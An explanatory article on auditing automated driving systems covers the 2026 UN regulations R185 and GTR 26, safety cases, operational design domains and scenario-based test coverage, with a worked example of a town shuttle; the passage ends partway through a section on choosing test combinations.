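# Auditing Autonomous Products: Operating Domains, Foreseeable Behaviour and Change After Approval

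## Autonomous products and the ways the law checks them

An autonomous product is a machine or program that selects its own actions in conditions its maker did not list individually. A washing machine runs unattended but does not fit this definition, because an engineer specified every step of every cycle. A robotaxi may encounter a cyclist swerving round a delivery van on a wet street at dusk, a situation for which no one wrote a specific instruction. Its software has to compute a response from its sensor readings, using rules or learned patterns general enough to produce some response to almost anything. Drones, crewless ships and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer also fit the definition, to varying degrees.

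Road vehicles have the most developed rules. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UN body, adopted UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) and UN Regulation No. 185 (R185). Both cover automated driving systems (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. Car regulators have usually relied mainly on fixed tests of the vehicle, but neither regulation does.

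### Why a fixed test does not settle the matter

To test a car's braking distance, a driver brings it to a set speed on a dry track and brakes hard, and an engineer measures how far it travels before it stops. The result is a good guide to braking in other conditions because braking distance depends on a few quantities (speed, mass, tyre grip and brake temperature) and varies smoothly with them, so a car that stops well from 100 km/h will also stop well from 95 km/h.

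An automated car can pass that test and still be dangerous, because it may not brake when it should. Whether it does depends on what the sensors picked up, how the software classified it and what the software predicted other road users would do. The number of possible conditions also grows quickly. Ten features of a traffic situation, each with five possible values, give 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, and real streets have far more than ten relevant features. Success in one combination is weak evidence of success in a similar one, because a change of lighting or clothing can be enough for a learned system to misclassify a pedestrian. And if regulators publish a short list of tests, makers can tune their systems to the list.

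This is harder with some newer designs, called "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Japan's delegation discussed them in an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues vehicle-regulation documents. The delegation was concerned that outsiders can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, and that engineers have trouble reproducing its behaviour and accident investigators have trouble finding the root cause.

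Tests still matter, but regulators want several kinds at once. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation*, a law firm's note on R185, describes a combination of simulation, controlled testing and real-world data, because no single method is sufficient. But according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 in March 2026 that the texts lean more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria. The performance requirements reflect this. One of them, quoted from the January draft in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), reads "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". It sets no measurable threshold, so somebody has to judge whether a given system complies.

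### Test, assessment, audit and certification

People use these four words loosely. A single example is enough to show how they differ. An imaginary car has a feature that drives it on motorways, at up to 110 km/h, while the person behind the wheel reads.

A *test* is a procedure with an observed result. For example, engineers send the car towards a stationary dummy vehicle on a track and record whether it stops and how much room is left. A simulator run is also a test.

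An *assessment* is a judgement about what the evidence establishes. Suppose the maker submits results from 40,000 simulated cases of another vehicle cutting in. An engineer at the authority must decide whether the simulator reproduces real tyres and sensors faithfully enough for the results to count, and whether the cases include the ones that matter.

In an *audit*, someone who did not do the work examines whether an organisation or product meets stated requirements. The auditor of the motorway car might pick twenty faults that test drivers reported last year and follow each through the company's records to see who ranked its severity, who signed off the repair and, if the company's procedure called for a new test, whether anyone ran it.

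*Certification* is a formal statement by a legally authorised person or body that the product or organisation meets the requirements. It has legal consequences because the manufacturer needs it to sell the car.

The four checks can give different results for the same car. It may pass every track test while an audit finds that the manufacturer loses half its fault reports, or it may brake late even though the manufacturer's records are immaculate. Regimes therefore combine the checks. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, provide for a safety management system at the manufacturer, criteria for assessing its safety concept and validation results (particularly virtual ones), and a final certificate. Certificates can cover the organisation as well as the vehicle. In September 2026 three industry associations objected to a proposal, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs,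 that a single authority should issue both the management-system certificates and the vehicle approval. They argued that manufacturers would end up getting the same management system approved two or three times.

### Safety cases and safety management systems

A *safety case* is a structured argument, made of claims backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under the draft GTR, as Sidley describe it, the claim at the top is that the ADS is free from unreasonable risk, and the manufacturer has to break that down into claims small enough to support. One small piece of the case for the motorway car could look like this:

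- **Claim:** when another vehicle cuts in closely on a dry motorway, the car avoids a collision wherever a careful driver could have done so.
- **Argument:** engineers sorted cut-ins by gap and speed difference, simulated every class, and checked the simulator against real runs on a track. In the collisions that remained, a careful driver could not have stopped or steered clear either.
- **Evidence:** the simulation logs, the track measurements, a comparison of the two, and an analysis of each remaining collision.

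Laying out the reasoning this way lets a reviewer challenge specific points. The reviewer may find that the track runs used only cars, so the comparison provides no evidence about motorcycles. Or the evidence may be sound but the claim too narrow, because the feature also operates in rain. The obvious weakness is that the manufacturer writes the case and wants it to succeed, so much depends on the reviewer's skill and access.

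A *safety management system* is an organisation's own processes for finding, reducing and monitoring risk over a product's life. The maker of the motorway car might have a rule that any report of late braking must reach a named engineer within a day, and that this engineer can stop a software release. Sidley describes a system that runs from development through production to the years after sale, with periodic independent audits, both internal and external. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, add that the obligations extend along the supply chain to software developers and service providers. Some of the authority's checks are fairly soft. Under draft guidance on R185 in GlobalAutoRegs, the authority verifies that the company's safety policy sets out principles and objectives, recognises the risks of ADS work, describes who is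 responsible for safety, gives evidence of commitment and explains how the company engages its staff in a culture of safety.

The safety case concerns the product, but it depends heavily on the company's management system. If engineers can drop failed simulation runs without anyone noticing, the logs in the example above are very weak evidence. A case written at release also goes out of date as reports come in from the road, unless someone is responsible for revising it.

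### Type approval and self-certification

Countries differ over who must confirm that a product complies, and when. Under *type approval*, an authority must approve a product type before anyone may sell it, and the approval then covers every unit built to that design. The EU and Japan regulate vehicles this way. Under *self-certification*, the manufacturer declares that its product complies, and the authority acts afterwards through investigations and recalls. The United States and Canada use this system for vehicles.

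The difference matters a good deal for autonomous products. A type-approval authority can keep the first car off the market until it accepts the safety case. A self-certifying manufacturer certifies against existing standards, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) noted in May that no US federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force. An American maker's certificate therefore covers features of a driverless car such as its brakes, lamps and crash protection, but not how well the car drives.

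### GTR 26 and R185

The same drafting group wrote both texts, and their technical content is largely shared. There are two because there are two treaties. R185 comes under a 1958 agreement whose parties include the EU, Japan and South Korea, and which provides for mutual recognition: a vehicle type approved in one participating country needs no further approval in another. The United States, Canada and China never joined that agreement. They belong to a second one, concluded in 1998, which produces global technical regulations and works for both type-approval and self-certifying countries. The EU is a party to both. (Australia is an oddity, a party to the 1958 agreement that issues no type approvals.)

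The two agreements also have different voting rules. Parties to the 1958 agreement decide by qualified majority and parties to the 1998 agreement by consensus, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2026). Each agreement has its own committee for these decisions, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* reports that both committees acted at the June session.

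After the June vote on R185, the United Nations (2026) issued a treaty notice, dated 30 July 2026, giving the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* put entry into force "roughly one month" after the vote, which cannot be right for R185. The regulation will not bind a party that has notified its disagreement, or its intention not to apply the regulation from the date it enters into force.

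GTR 26 has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into national law. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, each party to the 1998 agreement should start its own process for incorporating all or part of the text. A party that concludes it cannot do so sends WP.29 a written notice giving the reason. Countries may also set stricter rules than the GTR.

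| Jurisdiction | Regime for vehicles | How the UN texts acquire legal force there |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Type approval | R185 binds the EU under the 1958 agreement; publication in the EU's Official Journal completes its transposition |
| Japan | Type approval | R185, once in force, through national implementation |
| United States | Self-certification | GTR 26, only if NHTSA makes a rule |
| Canada | Self-certification | GTR 26, only if Transport Canada puts it into the national safety standards |

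The last two rows may turn out very differently. Sandhu and colleagues report that Transport Canada held a consultation in spring 2026 and has signalled an intention to incorporate the GTR. Sidley think the United States "almost certainly will not". One likely obstacle is that federal law requires US vehicle standards to be specific and objective, and a duty to argue convincingly that a system is free from unreasonable risk is hard to write that way. NHTSA has instead begun to update its voluntary guidance, with comments open until July 2027. China's delegate told the drafters' parent body in January that China's regulation builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions.

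What R185 will replace in the EU is less clear than the table suggests. The European Commission says that UN regulations enter the EU system either as requirements or as alternatives to EU legislation. The EU already has its own ADS rules, which the Commission amended in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Sandhu and colleagues expect compliance with R185 to become a condition of sale.

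R185 applies to cars, buses, vans, lorries and two classes of light vehicle (categories M1–M3, N1–N3, L6 and L7). GTR 26 uses the 1998 agreement's simpler classification and applies to categories 1 and 2, broadly vehicles for people and vehicles for goods (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Both cover systems that can ask a person to take over and systems that need no person at all. Neither covers driver assistance, where a human must supervise throughout. An earlier regulation, No. 157, dealt with automated lane-keeping, so descriptions of the June texts as the first global rules refer to automated driving in general.

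NHTSA's notice lists the main parts of the draft GTR. The first sets requirements for driving under the conditions the manufacturer designed the system for (its operational design domain), and the second covers how the system and its user interact. The others cover the manufacturer's duties, including the safety management system; the testing system and environment behind its results; the safety case; and monitoring after deployment. The vehicle must also carry a device that stores data about safety-relevant events. The framework assumes that the software does not keep learning in the car. On the same day, WP.29 amended about ninety older regulations so that rules written for vehicles with drivers also work for those with no steering wheel or pedals.

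Sections 6 and 7 of R185 contain the requirements, and section 8 sets out how authorities should assess them; the matching sections of GTR 26 are 4, 5 and 6. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom identified requirements with no assessment provision, assessment provisions with no requirement, and differences in wording between the two. It asked whether section 8 should be aligned with the rest, simplified or removed. For now, authorities will have to rely on a separate guidance and interpretation document, which went to WP.29's November session and which its drafters hoped would be adopted in March 2027. A new working group, due to first meet on 7 December 2026, has until January 2029 to propose amendments to R185 and GTR 26.

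## How an operating domain is specified

Both UN texts tie their driving requirements to the operational design domain (ODD). A claim that a car avoids collisions with vehicles cutting in means little without the roads, weather and traffic in which it holds. The manufacturer specifies these conditions, and the people who choose the tests, assess the safety case and investigate crashes all use that specification.

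### Design domain, target domain and current domain

The usual definition comes from the engineering society SAE International and is reproduced in *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), from the British standards body BSI. An ODD is the set of operating conditions in which a driving automation system, or a feature of one, is specifically designed to function. Notes to the definition mention environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. DGITM's *ODD description elements* (2022), a French ministry paper, traces the wording to a 2016 US Department of Transportation text that listed roadway types, speed range and environmental conditions.

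The phrase "a feature of one" means that a car with a motorway feature and a parking feature needs a separate ODD for each. The *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts WP.29, also defines the ODD for a feature, and a proposed amendment would change "The ADS" to "An ADS feature" in the passage on operation outside the domain.

An ODD records the conditions in which engineers intended a vehicle to operate, which may differ from those where it is deployed. HORIBA MIRA, the engineering firm that led a study of low-speed automated vehicles for the UK Department for Transport, therefore recommended a second description. *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), the firm's report, uses *target operational domain* for the conditions at the place of deployment and *current operational domain* for the conditions around the vehicle at a given moment.

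HORIBA MIRA illustrates the difference between the design and target domains with an ODD that includes roundabouts with a radius of 4 to 25 m, measured to the centre of the lane. If a survey of the intended route finds a roundabout with a radius of 3.8 m, the target domain contains something the engineers did not design for, and either the design or the route has to change.

The current domain can move outside the design domain within a minute. If a cloudburst starts while a vehicle built for light rain is on its route, the vehicle is outside its ODD, even if everyone involved knew that the town has cloudbursts. The current domain can also move outside the target domain. If a water main bursts and puts 5 cm of water on a street where the survey recorded no flooding, a vehicle designed for up to 10 cm is outside its target domain but still inside its ODD.

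### The taxonomy in ISO 34503

Before the international standard, engineers organised ODDs in several ways. The German PEGASUS project used six layers, running from the road itself up to digital information. BSI's specification PAS 1883 (2020) used three categories, and participants in HORIBA MIRA's project reported that the coming ISO standard would follow it closely. ISO published the standard in August 2023 as ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*. It mainly concerns SAE levels 3 and 4, systems that drive themselves within limits, either with a person ready to take over (level 3) or without one (level 4). A level 5 system would work everywhere, so it would have no limits to specify.

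ISO's 2022 draft divides every ODD into three classes:

- *Scenery* covers whatever stays in one place: zones, lanes, signs, road edges and surfaces, junctions, bridges and tunnels, and temporary structures such as road works. A drawbridge counts as scenery although it opens, because its location is fixed.
- *Environmental conditions* cover temperature, wind, rain, snow, particulates such as fog, illumination and, less obviously, data connectivity.
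- *Dynamic elements* cover the other traffic and the vehicle itself.

HORIBA MIRA had criticised PAS 1883 on some of these points. PAS 1883 groups road works with junctions, although road works change from week to week and testers have to treat them differently. It groups data links with fog, although engineers can design and control only the data link. It also includes the vehicle in the description of its own surroundings, where it arguably does not belong. ISO's draft kept all three arrangements. This probably does little harm in a single specification, since the attributes get written down whichever class they are in, but it can mislead someone who plans tests class by class.

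The standard also sets a format for the definition. A specifier can include a condition, exclude it, or permit it conditionally, and both people and software should be able to read the result. Boundaries must be objective, so the specifier has to give a measure for each attribute, such as defining "light rain" as less than 2.5 mm/h. Limits can depend on each other. In the draft's example, a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. Limits can also include time, such as up to two minutes of heavy rain.

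The scope of the ISO standard excludes both basic test procedures for the attributes and requirements for monitoring them. A manufacturer can therefore write "below 2.5 mm/h" and still conform without saying what instrument measures the rain, over how many minutes, or with what error. In the draft, ISO does expect the system to compare its surroundings with the ODD in near real time, but it leaves others to specify how well the system must do so.

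### A shuttle on a town loop

For example, a driverless shuttle might carry passengers round an 8 km loop in a town at up to 40 km/h, with a dispatcher watching from a control room. Its manufacturer could write the ODD like this.

| Class | Attribute | Unit | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Route | – | The mapped 8 km loop, clockwise |
| Scenery | Lane width | m | 2.8 to 3.6 |
| Scenery | Gradient | % | −8 to +8 |
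| Scenery | Roundabout radius, lane centre | m | 10 to 15 |
| Scenery | Road surface | – | Asphalt, dry or wet; no snow or ice |
| Scenery | Road works | m | Up to 50 m long, leaving a width of at least 3.0; no traffic directed by hand |
| Environment | Rainfall | mm/h | 0 to below 2.5 |
| Environment | Illumination | lux | 500 or more |
| Environment | Visibility | m | 150 or more |
| Environment | Air temperature | °C | 3 to 38 |
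| Dynamic | Other road users | – | Cars, vans, lorries, buses, motorcyclists, cyclists, pedestrians |
| Dynamic | Shuttle speed | km/h | 0 to 40 |

The limit of 500 lux is slightly more than the light at sunset under a clear sky, so the shuttle does not run at night. The table is much more useful to a tester than a brochure description such as "daytime operation in good weather", because it shows that 2.4 mm/h of rain is within the limit and 2.6 mm/h is not.

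#### An attribute that nobody can measure on board

Rainfall is difficult to monitor. A common type of rain gauge collects water in a small bucket that tips after every 0.2 mm of rain. At 2.5 mm/h it tips once every 4.8 minutes, during which the shuttle can travel 3.2 km, or 40% of the loop. A sensor on the windscreen reacts within seconds, but it detects drops on the glass, and the number of drops depends on the shuttle's speed as well as the rain.

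The manufacturer could replace rainfall with something the shuttle can measure, such as the distance at which its laser scanner still picks up roadside posts. It could take readings from a weather station and let the dispatcher decide, which ISO's draft allows during trials. Or it could keep rainfall as the attribute and set the working limit at, say, 1.5 mm/h to leave a margin for error. The table already makes a similar substitution by using temperature in place of ice, which is difficult to see. The 3 °C limit is meant to keep the shuttle away from ice, but a shaded street can stay frozen when the air is at 4 °C.

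#### Two conditions that are safe singly and dangerous together

The table permits a wet road and it permits an 8% slope. Whether it should permit both at once depends on how far the shuttle travels before it stops. With a reaction time *t*, speed *v*, tyre grip *μ* and gradient *s* (negative downhill), the distance is roughly

*d = vt + v² / 2g(μ + s)*

where *g* is 9.81 m/s². At 40 km/h, with half a second to react and plausible values for grip (0.7 dry, 0.4 wet), the results are as follows.

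| | Level road | 8% downhill |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 14.5 m | 15.7 m |
| Wet | 21.3 m | 25.2 m |

Suppose parked vans cut the clear view to 24 m at several bends. The shuttle can stop within that distance on a wet level road and on a dry hill, but not on a wet hill. It can therefore satisfy every row of the table and still hit a person standing beyond the bend. A conditional limit fixes this by setting a maximum speed of 30 km/h on wet surfaces wherever the road falls by more than 4%. This reduces the stopping distance on the steepest stretch to about 15 m.

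*ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a proposal from WMG, an engineering department at the University of Warwick, asked for the draft UN guidance to describe links between ODD "attributes and their respective values" instead of "parameters", because the dependency often exists only at certain values. For example, gradient and wetness do not interact much on a slope of 1%.

Finding these combinations is laborious because twelve rows make 66 pairs and 220 groups of three, and the format does not show which are dangerous. The table also applies only when the shuttle's equipment is working. HORIBA MIRA recommended pairing the domain with a "minimum equipment list", an idea borrowed from aviation, so that a failed sensor moves the vehicle to a more restricted domain. For example, a shuttle that had lost one laser scanner might be limited to dry roads and 20 km/h.

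#### Anything the table does not mention

A horse and rider come round the corner. Horses are not in the table. Is the shuttle still inside its ODD?

Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, distinguish two conventions for defining a domain. A *restrictive* definition includes only what it lists, so a horse that it doesn't mention is outside the domain. A *permissive* definition includes everything it doesn't exclude, so the same horse is inside, and a shuttle's manufacturer should have made sure that the vehicle copes with it.

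Under ISO's draft, a specifier who names a broad attribute also accepts all its predefined sub-attributes, mentioned or not. If the shuttle's table had permitted "rain", the manufacturer would have claimed that the shuttle can drive in a downpour. If the table had permitted "vulnerable road users", it would have included wheelchair users, because the draft's definition of that term includes people with reduced mobility. The draft also lets specifiers omit attributes that are not relevant to the system, so a missing row can mean that the condition is forbidden, that a broader row covers it, or that the manufacturer thought it made no difference.

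Such omissions include road users common in towns as well as rare animals. ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, complained that the draft EU rules on compliance assessment did not systematically include wheelchair users and e-scooters. On a restrictive reading of the shuttle's table, the shuttle is outside its ODD whenever an e-scooter passes.

The table probably should not have a single default. A restrictive reading of the weather rows reduces service but is workable, because the shuttle can refuse to set off in snow. A permissive reading makes more sense for other road users who may lawfully be on the street, because the shuttle cannot control whether it meets a horse, for example, and by the time it recognises the exception it has to respond anyway. ISO's draft states that no practical ODD will cover everything in the target domain, and therefore calls for objective boundaries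 and fallback manoeuvres.

### Making the specification machine-readable

Engineers who run thousands of simulations cannot check each one against a printed table, so they need software that can read the domain specification and reject errors in it.

Skoglund and colleagues wrote the ISO 34503 taxonomy in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuration files. Their template has a field for each attribute, often with limits and a default value. Lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 m and defaults to 2.7 m. Direction of travel has no default, so the user must state whether traffic keeps right or left. The template caps the speed limit of a lane at 30. The researchers built a sample Swedish ODD with a limit of 15, exported it as a standard data file and drew it as a tree diagram for human reviewers. When they changed the limit to 31, Pkl produced no file and returned an error showing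 the broken rule, the offending value and the line.

The researchers judged the result against eight criteria they had drawn up from standards and discussions with assessment experts, and found that it fully met five and partly met three. The code does not refer back to the taxonomy, so a person has to check that each parameter keeps its meaning. Pkl has no version management of its own. Testers would also need tools for comparing ODDs, which the researchers leave to future work. They describe the result as an initial proof of concept that may contain errors.

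The experiment with 31 shows only that Pkl enforced a limit the template's author had typed in. Pkl could not check whether 30 was a safe figure. The printed template also gives the speed without a unit, so 30 km/h and 30 mph would look identical.

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) presents a tool that translates ODDs into logical formulas. The ODDs are written in YAML, a plain-text format that non-programmers can follow. The formulas are written for a *solver*, a program that determines whether any combination of values could make a set of formulas true. Engineers can use the solver to check whether an ODD contradicts itself, or whether it is compatible with a description of the current situation.

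Their worked example is a parking assistant, and its domain comes to this:

*inside = (length > 12 m and curve) and not ((puddle or snow) and (on the shoulder or partly in the lane))*

The researchers then described a situation with a length of 13 m, a curve, a snow-covered surface and a location on the shoulder. The solver returned "unsatisfiable", meaning the situation is outside the domain. When they asked only about the first bracket, it returned "satisfiable". Snow and the shoulder are each acceptable here but not together, the same pattern as the shuttle's wet hill.

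The researchers also ran 145 tests that compared the tool's translations with the expected output. To measure speed, they checked between 10 and 5,000 situations against a domain with six variables and another with 1,000. The time rose roughly in proportion to the number of situations. The tool also worked on carmakers' own specifications, but confidentiality agreements prevent the researchers from publishing those. The paper describes the check for contradictions but gives no example of a contradictory domain.

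That check would find some errors in the shuttle's table. If one line required at least 500 lux and another, copied from a night trial, required less than 50, no situation could satisfy both and the solver would report the conflict. If somebody typed 25 mm/h instead of 2.5, the formulas would still be consistent and the solver would find nothing wrong. A Pkl template with a sensible upper limit on rainfall would catch that mistake, so the two approaches complement each other.

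The second use can give misleading results. A solver looks for *some* set of values that makes the formulas true, and it can fill in any value that the input leaves open. Suppose the shuttle is descending the 8% hill at 40 km/h and its sensors have not reported whether the road is wet. The solver can set the road to dry and return "satisfiable", which an engineer may read as "inside the domain". A cautious engineer would instead ask whether the known facts are compatible with being *outside* the domain. The shuttle is certain to be inside only if they are not. The horse example raises a similar problem. A condition that appears in none of the formulas cannot make them false, so in practice this kind of encoding gives a permissive domain, whether or not its author intended one.

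### Incentives in drawing the boundary

ISO's draft lets the manufacturer decide the ODD boundary and lets whoever writes the ODD choose the level of detail. The UN texts do not standardise the description either. The ADS IWG, the working group that drafted them, lists an ODD description taxonomy among the items the original versions did not address. Manufacturers therefore have a good deal of freedom in how they specify an ODD, and they have some reasons to misuse it.

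HORIBA MIRA noted that testing a broad ODD could cost vastly more than testing the one route on which a vehicle will run, which is a good reason for an early shuttle service to start small. But a vehicle whose domain excludes rain above 2.5 mm/h can still meet heavier rain. When a level 3 car reaches its limit, a person who may have been reading a minute earlier has to take over in conditions that the engineers found too difficult. Shuttle passengers may be stuck at the roadside in a storm. The manufacturer's safety record inside the domain can therefore look excellent while users bear the risk outside it.

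How far this happens depends partly on who counts the crashes that follow a system's exit from its operational design domain (ODD). In an October 2026 paper on GlobalAutoRegs, the UK set out three options for what certain systems should record after leaving their ODD. Until the regulators choose one, a collision shortly after an exit may be poorly documented.

Commercial pressure, by contrast, favours a broad domain, since a robotaxi that stops for every shower will lose customers. HORIBA MIRA quoted Waymo, the robotaxi company, as aiming in 2020 for a domain broad enough for everyday driving. A manufacturer under both pressures may be tempted to specify a vague domain, such as "urban roads in normal weather", which sounds broad to the buyer but commits the manufacturer to very little. After a crash in fog, the company can argue that fog was not normal weather. ISO's rule on sub-attributes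 helps guard against this, because under it a manufacturer that writes "urban roads" has claimed every predefined kind of urban road and needs evidence for all of them. The rule only helps where an authority or a customer insists on the standard. A city council could do so by writing its own ODD into the contract for a shuttle service, a use that ISO's draft mentions.

HORIBA MIRA's remedy was to tie approval to a place. The manufacturer could keep a generic ODD, but the target domain would have to name the route or area, and a significant share of the testing would take place there. A system tested only in Greenwich and Coventry could not get approval for Milton Keynes. An American industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, had recommended something similar in 2020, when it suggested that developers pick a mapped route first and then derive its attributes. Many of the stakeholders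 HORIBA MIRA surveyed disagreed. A significant minority saw no need for a target domain alongside the ODD, and some wanted to "approve once, deploy anywhere", because testing each location would make it expensive to expand.

The UN guidance is moving toward the objectors' position. Under wording that UNECE posted in July 2026, a new area within the existing ODD might not require a change to it, provided the manufacturer has considered the conditions there. This gives manufacturers an incentive to write the ODD in general terms, and much depends on how "considered" is interpreted. The UK has also pointed out that the UN texts never define "area of operation".

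### Whether other people's behaviour belongs in the domain

Two towns can have the same lane widths, rainfall and mix of traffic but be very different to drive in, because pedestrians in one wait for the green light and pedestrians in the other cross wherever there is a gap. Does the ODD have to record this difference?

Delegates disagreed about the contents of the ODD well before the present texts existed. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs from before April 2020 records that the UK asked whether the drafters had settled on "operational design domain" or "operational domain", and that the US mentioned a Chinese proposal for a third term, "Operational Design Conditions". In ISO's draft, the ODD describes conditions but not behaviour, and a test *scenario* adds what other road users do in those conditions.

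The case for including behaviour is that it affects safety at least as much as lane width does. A representative of vulnerable road users told HORIBA MIRA that cyclists typically ride at 10 or 15 mph, but that some reach 30 mph where the street isn't too crowded. If the shuttle's engineers assumed that cyclists ride at 15 mph, anyone planning to run it on a long hill needs to know, because cyclists may come down the hill faster than that.

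But a limit on behaviour is different from a limit on rain, because the shuttle can wait in the depot until the rain stops but can detect a pedestrian about to run into the road only when it happens. If a manufacturer could write "pedestrians cross at marked crossings" into its ODD, it could also treat everyone who crosses elsewhere as outside the domain, and so avoid responsibility for the hardest part of urban driving. This seems a strong reason not to define the ODD's limits by how people behave, even though the evidence has to cover their behaviour.

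WMG's position in the UN talks is compatible with that. The draft guidance had included "no new behaviours or traffic flows" in its passage on the ODD. In a companion proposal under the same title, also dated April 2026, WMG objected that this was wrong because the ODD contains no definition of traffic behaviour. It suggested referring to traffic density and types of dynamic element, which an ODD can contain, and moving behaviour to the text on traffic laws. The wording UNECE posted in July follows this division. The manufacturer must amend the safety case if traffic laws or behaviour in a new area differ from those the system has been shown to handle, even if the ODD stays the same.

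The two towns' ODD tables therefore don't show that the second town needs new evidence. Someone has to notice that people there behave differently and judge that the difference is large enough to matter. The manufacturer is usually the first to know, but it would also have to pay for the extra work.

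## How tests are shown to cover a domain

The shuttle's table lists conditions but no events, and a test needs both. Engineers have to add events such as a cyclist overtaking, a van door opening or a scanner failing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that they cannot list every conceivable driving situation, so the tests have to cover the essential ones. The manufacturer decides which situations are essential and then has to persuade an authority that it chose well.

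### From a situation to a test run

Engineers usually start with a *functional scenario*, a description in words such as "a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van while the shuttle is going downhill". They then list the quantities that matter and give each a range, which makes a *logical scenario*. Choosing one value from each range makes a *concrete scenario*, which a simulator or a track crew can run.

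| Quantity | Range (logical) | One run (concrete) |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle speed | 10 to 40 km/h | 32 km/h |
| Gradient | −8 to 0% | −6% |
| Surface | Dry or wet | Wet |
| Distance at which the pedestrian appears | 5 to 40 m | 18 m |
| Pedestrian's walking speed | 0.5 to 3 m/s | 1.4 m/s |

Under ISO 34505, published in 2025, a run also needs an objective, a platform (simulator, track or road) and an expected result to count as a *test case*. By the stopping-distance formula used for the wet hill, the shuttle in the right-hand column needs 16.3 m to stop, so the expected result is a stop about 1.7 m short of the pedestrian. At 34 km/h it would need 18.1 m and would not stop in time.

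Some test runs are impossible to pass. At 40 km/h the shuttle travels 5.6 m before its brakes act, so it cannot stop for a pedestrian who appears 5 m ahead. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) requires that a critical test case be one the vehicle could handle. This rule is fair for grading the brakes, but a tester who discards every impossible run may never ask whether the shuttle should have been travelling at 40 km/h past a row of parked vans.

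*A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) describes one procedure for choosing test values. The procedure first uses combinatorial methods to choose which intervals of values to combine, then draws specific numbers from those intervals, often according to how common they are on real roads. A clustering algorithm then groups the hazardous results, and the centre of each group becomes a test. This saves a lot of work, but because the centre of a group represents its typical members, the tests may miss an isolated, unusual hazard.

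R185 distinguishes nominal, critical and failure situations. Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, a software company's guide to the regulation, describes nominal situations as normal driving, critical situations as those that need prompt action to avoid or soften a crash, and failure situations as those in which a fault compromises the system's ability to drive. For the shuttle, following a bus down the hill is nominal, the pedestrian behind the van is critical, and the loss of a laser scanner is a failure. The scanner could also fail just as the pedestrian steps out, a combination that a test plan can easily miss if it fills each category separately.

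### What R185 requires

The regulation's main duties on coverage, as Foretellix quote them, are these.

| Paragraph of R185 | Duty |
|---|---|
| 7.3.2.13 | The manufacturer describes how it finds and generates scenarios, using data, expert knowledge and random methods |
| 7.3.2.14 | The manufacturer describes how it selects among them, including cases that call for a fallback |
| 7.3.2.16(a) | The manufacturer explains its method, metrics and targets for reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries |
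| 8.3.1.4(g) | The assessor checks for reasonable coverage of foreseeable conditions and events in the intended area, including at and beyond the ODD boundary |
| 8.3.2.1.2 | The assessor checks that simulation, track and real-world results together cover enough to support the safety case |
| 8.3.2.4.1.5 | The assessor checks whether the tests are suitable evidence, particularly in coverage, consistency and relevance |

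(Foretellix give the first as 5.3.2.13, which appears to be its number in GTR 26.)

Foretellix, who sell software for measuring coverage, make claims that go beyond the clauses they quote. They write that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation. None of the quoted clauses contains such a rule, and real-world driving is one of the three sources of results that the assessor has to combine. Foretellix also call R185 the first regulation to make manufacturers prove coverage of the ODD, but the EU's 2022 rules for automated vehicles already required the selected test cases to provide "sufficient test coverage for all scenarios, test parameters and environmental influences". *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reproduces this passage. Other accounts agree with Foretellix that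 manufacturers must show coverage. Inside Global Tech, for example, describe regulators auditing the manufacturer's scenario analysis for coverage of reasonably foreseeable conditions.

None of these clauses sets a percentage, and there is no threshold for what counts as "foreseeable". The manufacturer proposes a metric and a target, and the assessor decides whether they are reasonable. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on paragraph 8.3.2.1.2 that would let assessors judge coverage by operating environment, driving competency, type of scenario and compliance with traffic rules, and by how these depend on one another. According to a footnote, none of these is enough on its own.

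An annex to R185 also lets manufacturers measure coverage by what the system did in the tests, as well as by the scenarios tested. The two measures can differ considerably. Suppose 500 simulated runs include a cyclist, but in 480 of them the shuttle is standing at a stop when the cyclist goes by. The scenarios cover cyclists thoroughly, but the shuttle has shown only 20 times that it can drive near one.

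Tests beyond the boundary have a different expected result from tests inside it. The shuttle is not expected to finish its loop in snow, but it should stop safely or not set off. An assessor can check this too. Draft guidance on paragraph 8.3.3.1, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, allows confirmatory tests inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, and lets assessors run them in simulation if the simulator is suited to the purpose.

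### Twenty tests out of 4,096

Six attributes of the shuttle's situation are road surface, gradient, speed, length of clear view, light, and type of road user. If engineers choose four values for each, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Testing them all is manageable in a simulator but not on a track.
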